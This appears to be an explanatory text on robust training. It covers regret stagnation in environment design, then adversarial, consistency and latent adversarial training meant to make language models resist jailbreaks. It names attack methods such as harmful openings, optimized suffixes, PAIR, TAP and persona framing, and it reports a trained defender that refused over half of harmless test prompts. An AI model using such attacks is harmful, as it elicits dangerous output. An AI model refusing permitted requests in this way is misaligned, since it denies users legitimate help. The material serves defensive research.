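An agent can have high regret even when it cannot improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side. It can do no better than guess, which earns zero on average, so its regret is 1 in each maze.

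Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the best return is 0.9. Regret on these mazes never exceeds 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing the T-mazes even if the agent has learned nothing about ordinary ones. The agent's worst-case regret is already as low as possible, and training stops improving the agent. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

One experiment used a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some levels the agent could see which lever was correct, and a right or wrong choice earned 1 or -1. In others the answer was hidden and the rewards were ten times as large. Random guessing with the answer hidden gives an average return of about -9.7 and a regret of about 19.7, while regret with the answer visible is never more than 2. Prioritized level replay with exact regret therefore trained the agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers.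 The resulting agent did as well as possible when the answer was hidden, but failed when it was visible.

Their refinement of minimax regret solves the problem in stages:

1. Find a policy that minimizes the largest regret, and note which levels the adversary chose.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those levels.
3. Remove those levels and minimize the largest regret on the rest, changing the policy only in other situations.
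4. Repeat until no levels remain.

The final policy keeps the original worst-case guarantee, and each stage either lowers the largest regret on the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged. In the lever game, the first stage handles the levels where the answer is hidden, and in a later stage the agent learns to pull the correct lever when it can see it. An agent trained with ReMiDi, an algorithm based on this idea, learned to choose the correct lever whenever it was visible.

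ReMiDi also did better in simulated robotics. Some levels asked a robot to walk, while others asked it to guess an action that nothing in its observations revealed. These are the average returns for walking without disturbances:

| Robot | Prioritized level replay | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | -50 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | -19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

Stagnation does not occur in the three mazes from the goal misgeneralization experiments because the agent sees the whole level. For cases where the agent cannot see the whole level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, in which the shortfall in deployment is at most $\varepsilon + g$. Here $g$ is the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve, minus the smallest average regret any policy can achieve on the deployment mix. In the T-maze example, if deployment contains only ordinary, fully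 solvable mazes, $g$ is $1 - 0 = 1$. Since returns in those mazes never exceed 0.9, an agent that never reaches the goal would still satisfy the guarantee.

Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce stagnation, which they say has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Imperfect regret estimates may even have helped hide it. The max-latest estimate for a T-maze would be high, because a lucky guess sets the maximum at 1, but an estimate based on predicted returns might not be. ReMiDi also requires knowing whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier set of levels. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their small environments, but that may be impractical in larger ones.

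## Does training on hard cases make language models behave more safely?

Training on hard cases makes language models refuse harmful requests more reliably when someone tries to trick them, and part of the gain carries over to tricks that weren't in the training data. But some of these models also refuse harmless requests that look like attacks, which suggests they have learned a surface cue alongside or instead of the intended rule.

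### Why oversample rare catastrophes?

Researchers usually show an image classifier hard examples more often because shortcuts fail on them. For a language model that could do serious damage, another reason to train on hard cases is that its worst failures may be so rare that none occur during ordinary training.

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate an average that depends heavily on rare cases. It draws cases from a distribution $q$ that contains more of them than the natural distribution $p$, then multiplies each loss by $p/q$ to correct for this:

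$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\ell(x)\big]$$

The average stays the same, but the estimate becomes more precise if $q$ favours the cases with the largest losses.

Suppose one situation in a million gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, and the model does it one time in ten. Each catastrophe costs 1,000,000 and everything else costs nothing, so the true average cost is 0.1 per situation. Here are two ways to estimate it from 10,000 situations:

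| | Random sample | Half drawn from dangerous situations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of dangerous situations | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Expected number of catastrophes | 0.001 | 500 |
| Cost of each catastrophe after weighting | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Standard error of the estimated cost | 3.2 | 0.004 |

About 999 in 1,000 random samples would contain no catastrophe, so the estimated harm would be zero and training on them would not discourage the behaviour. Matching the precision of the second column would take about 5 billion random situations.

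Developers who oversample dangerous cases often leave out the correction $p/q$. Leaving it out changes the objective, so that in this example each dangerous situation would count a million times as much as an ordinary one. Developers may want this, because the log-loss does not reflect how much worse a catastrophe is than a clumsy sentence.

The argument assumes that the worst rare actions do much more harm than the best rare actions do good. An AI system might also have rare chances to do great good, for example by warning people about a security flaw that another system was about to exploit. If such chances mattered as much as the catastrophes, there would be the same reason to oversample them.

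The sample must also cover every kind of dangerous situation. If the developer can produce only half of the kinds that occur, and the model fails equally often on all of them, the estimate will be 0.05 instead of 0.1. Its standard error will still be tiny, so the estimate will look reliable.

### An injury classifier under attack

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to make failures extremely rare on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Their system, built at Redwood Research, had to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one sentence in which no character was injured. One language model wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters scored each for injury and rejected those above a threshold. The researchers counted any injury that the classifier let through as a catastrophe.

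The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, mostly from fan fiction. They then attacked it in three rounds, retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored as safe. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the team kept the versions that still got past the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.
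3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score. This added 4,904 examples.

Each time, the team removed an equal number of ordinary snippets, so that the total amount of data did not change. The results before and after all three rounds were:

| Classifier | Injuries missed in ordinary snippets | Minutes per successful attack, with tool | Minutes per successful attack, without tool |
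|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 2 of 2,447 | 13 | 20 |
| After three rounds | 2 of 2,447 | 26 | 44 |

After adversarial training, the attacks took about twice as long, but the failure rate on ordinary snippets did not change. It was already very low because of the strict threshold, which made the classifier reject about a quarter of harmless snippets. Raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. With only two misses, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a test of 100,033 snippets was too small to show whether adversarial training had helped on ordinary text.

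Most attacks that worked on earlier classifiers failed on the final one, while attacks that worked on the final one also fooled most of the earlier ones. Training had therefore removed weaknesses without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant. In one, a character who has just died sees her father in the afterlife, which only implies that he has died too.

Redwood Research later took a more cautious view. It had aimed to build a classifier with no failures that anyone could find, and the project fell well short. In about 40 minutes, a researcher using the tool wrote a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the story a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

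The classifier had also barely learned its hard examples. At the usual threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation snippets as safe, although most contained injuries. The team suspected much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing signs of their own attacks. They also thought many failures came from the small model's limited understanding of the text, which a larger model might fix without any progress on safety methods.

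### Refusals that begin after a harmful opening

Later work changed the training data of the model that writes the answer. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability that it gives a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.0009, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if an attacker can write the first token, the model still produces the rest with probability 0.9.

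Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training had changed two families of open models mainly in the first few tokens of their answers. One of these models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the version without safety training start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

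Opening with a refusal is therefore a shortcut. A model that has learned it rarely produces a harmful opening during training, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one. Human-written training examples don't provide that practice either, because nobody naturally starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses.

Qi and colleagues created such examples artificially. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Half the time, they put the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, with $k$ chosen at random from 1 to 100. The rest of the time, $k$ was zero. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimize

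$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;+\; 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term trains the model to refuse even after a harmful opening, and the second trains it to keep giving its original answers $y'$ to harmless instructions $x'$.

They tested the model with three kinds of attack. One supplied a harmful opening. Another added a string of text that a program had optimized to make the model start by agreeing. The third tried different settings for how randomly the model chooses its tokens. The percentages are the shares of harmful requests that the model answered:

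| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized text, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Random settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Random settings, third set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Attacks using harmful openings, which the training imitates directly, almost stopped working. The training also made the other attacks less successful, but optimized text still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. General usefulness fell slightly. In comparisons with an older model, judges preferred the model's answers 49.5% of the time after retraining, down from 51.8% before.

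The method gives less protection against someone who can fine-tune the model. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues found that their version of the model was also vulnerable, though less so in several cases.

More recent work suggests that how the training data is organized can also deepen refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a curriculum with standard preference training, in which a model learns to favour one response over another. Averaged over three models, the curriculum raised a measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the response from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also resisted harmful openings better.

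### The same answer with and without a misleading prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, point out that jailbreaks and sycophancy are similar. In both, the model behaves well when asked plainly, but an irrelevant addition to the prompt changes its answer. Such an addition is a perturbation, because it doesn't change the right response.

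Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training, has three steps:

1. Give the current model a plain prompt and record its response.
2. Add misleading text to the prompt, such as a user's stated preference for a wrong answer.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the altered prompt.

AugMix's consistency penalty does something similar for images, but AugMix also trains on the correct labels. Consistency training uses only the model's own responses, so nobody has to write new responses when the developer's rules change. However, it cannot correct a bad response to the plain prompt, and could make a model consistently unsafe.

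For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. This combines perturbation with hard example mining, because it keeps only the altered requests that the current model fails to refuse.

The training reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of harmful requests. The tests included some types of jailbreak not in the training data. The training also reduced sycophancy. Models became less likely to accept a user's wrong answer, and their accuracy on the original questions did not fall.

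A second method, activation consistency training, works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{altered prompt}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(\text{plain prompt})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ is the model before training. The loss covers only the text at the end that both prompts share.

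To check whether the idea could work, the researchers copied activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small model, as it processed the altered one. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Training raised the figure only to 64%, less than half the gain from copying.

The two methods worked about equally well on sycophancy but differed on jailbreaks. These are averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful:

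| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| On activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| On responses | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| On both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Training on responses stopped far more jailbreaks, but the model refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the test, which is called over-refusal. The test exaggerates how often ordinary users would be refused, because it contains only harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It is also small, with 191 requests. Some other training settings improved safety less but caused less over-refusal.

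The methods also affected the models' internal activations differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained another model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same responses to plain and altered prompts, its activations on the two prompts moved further apart. A model can therefore learn to respond consistently while processing a prompt with misleading text very differently from the plain one.

### Attacks on internal activations

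Latent adversarial training disturbs activations as harmfully as possible, rather than bringing them closer together, and trains the model to behave well anyway. Text is harder to attack directly because a word can't be changed slightly. Activations are numbers, so projected gradient descent can adjust them in small steps, as it does with pixels.

If $f$ stands for the model's lower layers and $g$ for the rest, the objective is

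$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training uses the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training but perturbs a hidden layer instead of the input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that this could address failures that developers have not found. Finding the exact words that trigger a failure can be very hard, but perturbing the activations might produce the same internal state directly. However, some of the states produced this way may not correspond to any possible input.

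Casper and colleagues tested the method on Redwood's injury data, using snippets that contractors had written to fool the earlier classifiers. They measured the best available trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary snippets and accuracy on these attacks. Attacking a hidden layer improved the trade-off by only 1.1% more than attacking the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The evidence for an advantage was much stronger for images. On ImageNet, with 18 kinds of attack not used in training, the improvement was 68% larger than with ordinary adversarial training.

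In a targeted version, the attacker aims for a specific harmful answer $\tilde y_i$, choosing $\delta_i$ to make that answer as likely as possible. The model then trains to refuse in spite of the disturbance. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied this to four layers of Llama-3-8B, together with attacks on the embeddings. They compared the result with ordinary refusal training, which uses pairs of harmful answers and refusals. The first four rows of the table show how often attacks succeeded:

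| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Prompts rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Optimized text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Optimized text after many harmful examples | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

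Training included none of these four attacks, so the improvement from training on internal disturbances carried over to real prompts. Ordinary refusal training made one attack more successful, while the combined method made all four less successful. But the last column also includes the attacks on the embeddings, so the table does not show how much the hidden-layer attacks contributed.

There was almost no over-refusal on this test, which used harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. The researchers identified refusals by searching for common phrases, so they may have missed some. The result is not directly comparable with the 75.5% for consistency training, because the two tests used different requests.

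The combined method took nine times as many passes through the network as ordinary refusal training, which is modest for adversarial training. In a comparison on the older Llama-2 model, a method that searches for optimized text during training took more than 6,500 times as many.

### An attacker that learns its own attacks

A defence trained on a fixed list of jailbreaks may learn only that list. In *CHASE* (2026), Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues instead train one language model to invent attacks and another to resist them. The attacker rewrites harmful requests and learns from the reward

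$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}$$

The attacker's reward is the product of two scores, each between 0 and 1. $S_{\text{bypass}}$ is zero if the defender refuses, and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing its answer is. $I_{\text{intent}}$ measures how well the answer fulfils the original request. Multiplying the scores gives an attacker no reward for turning the request into something harmless, whereas averaging them would give it up to half the maximum reward.

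The attacker had no examples of known jailbreaks and learned by trial and error to disguise harmful requests, including with fictional scenes and invented personas. The researchers then trained the defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites that had jailbroken it.

Training began with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The defender nearly always refused the plain requests and nearly always answered the rewritten versions, so it could learn little from most prompts, as happens with mathematics problems that are too hard. Even so, its refusal rate on the rewritten requests rose from 0% to 48%.

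To make the refusals more consistent, the researchers generated many responses to each rewrite, selected the best refusal, and fine-tuned the defender on it. If none of the responses was a refusal, another model wrote one. The fine-tuning data also included ordinary harmless requests with helpful answers.

The tests used five attack methods that were absent from training. Scores run from 0, when the defender refuses, to 1, when it gives a fully convincing and specific harmful answer. Each pair of numbers is the average before and after training:

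| Attack | BeaverTails requests | JailbreakBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewrites the prompt after each refusal) | 0.629 → 0.451 | 0.705 → 0.565 |
| TAP (searches a branching tree of rewrites) | 0.575 → 0.310 | 0.501 → 0.229 |
| AutoDAN (mutates prompts over generations) | 0.618 → 0.304 | 0.509 → 0.128 |
| PAP (uses persuasion techniques) | 0.472 → 0.241 | 0.646 → 0.298 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.091 → 0.079 | 0.040 → 0.115 |

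The average score fell by 43.2%. Apart from translation, the defence worked least well against PAIR, probably because PAIR adapts to the defender's refusals and the training used only single prompts. Translation became more effective on one set of requests, although its score remained low. A separate set of handwritten role-play prompts still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

To test whether the learned attacks mattered, Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the training with successful PAIR prompts instead of the attacker's rewrites. The average reduction was then only 28.6%, and the gap between the two kinds of training was widest on the attacks least like PAIR. This fits the finding for image corruptions that training on a wider range of alterations transfers better. Further rounds of attack and defence also helped, and the reduction reached 76.0% after three.

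### The intended rule or a surface cue?

A model that resists more jailbreaks may have learned to recognize disguised harmful requests, or it may have learned to refuse anything that looks disguised. Testing it on harmless requests with the same kind of wording can distinguish these explanations. Testing it on jailbreaks alone can't, because both explanations lead to refusal.

The CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless instructions. Its results were very different on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones:

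| Type of safe prompt | Answered |
|---|---|
| Private details of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with two meanings | 44% |
| Discrimination involving real groups but nonsensical grounds | 44% |
| Discrimination involving nonsensical groups | 40% |
| Harmful-sounding actions against safe targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Private details of fictional characters | 16% |
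| Safe settings such as games and stories | 8% |
| All safe prompts | 44.4% |

The defender refused 99% of the unsafe prompts in the same test, but it also refused more than half of the safe ones. It discussed a real public figure much more readily than a fictional character, which is hard to explain if its refusals depended on potential harm. Markasserithodi and colleagues acknowledge that the model responds to how a request is framed rather than to what the user intends. Its score on a general test of conversation also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mostly because it did worse on tasks that require reasoning.

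They argue that the over-refusal is partly a strength because most jailbreaks in circulation use some form of pretending. A developer might accept it in a system that has no reason to discuss fiction. In a general assistant, it would block many legitimate requests and do little to stop attacks that use translation or handwritten personas the model does not recognize.

The training data probably explain this. The attacker's fictional framings always came with a harmful request, while the harmless examples were ordinary instructions that weren't specifically chosen to include fiction. Refusing fiction therefore worked almost as well in training as judging harm, just as heading for the corner of a maze works when the cheese is always there. Training on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks would separate the two rules. Irpan and colleagues also expect that adding harmless requests that look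 harmful would reduce over-refusal in their method, but they left them out to compare the methods on their own.

Training on hard cases can leave a hidden behaviour in place, or even strengthen it, if none of the cases contains the behaviour's trigger. Casper and colleagues found this in some of their experiments with language models. This problem is harder to detect than excessive refusal, which is visible in a test.
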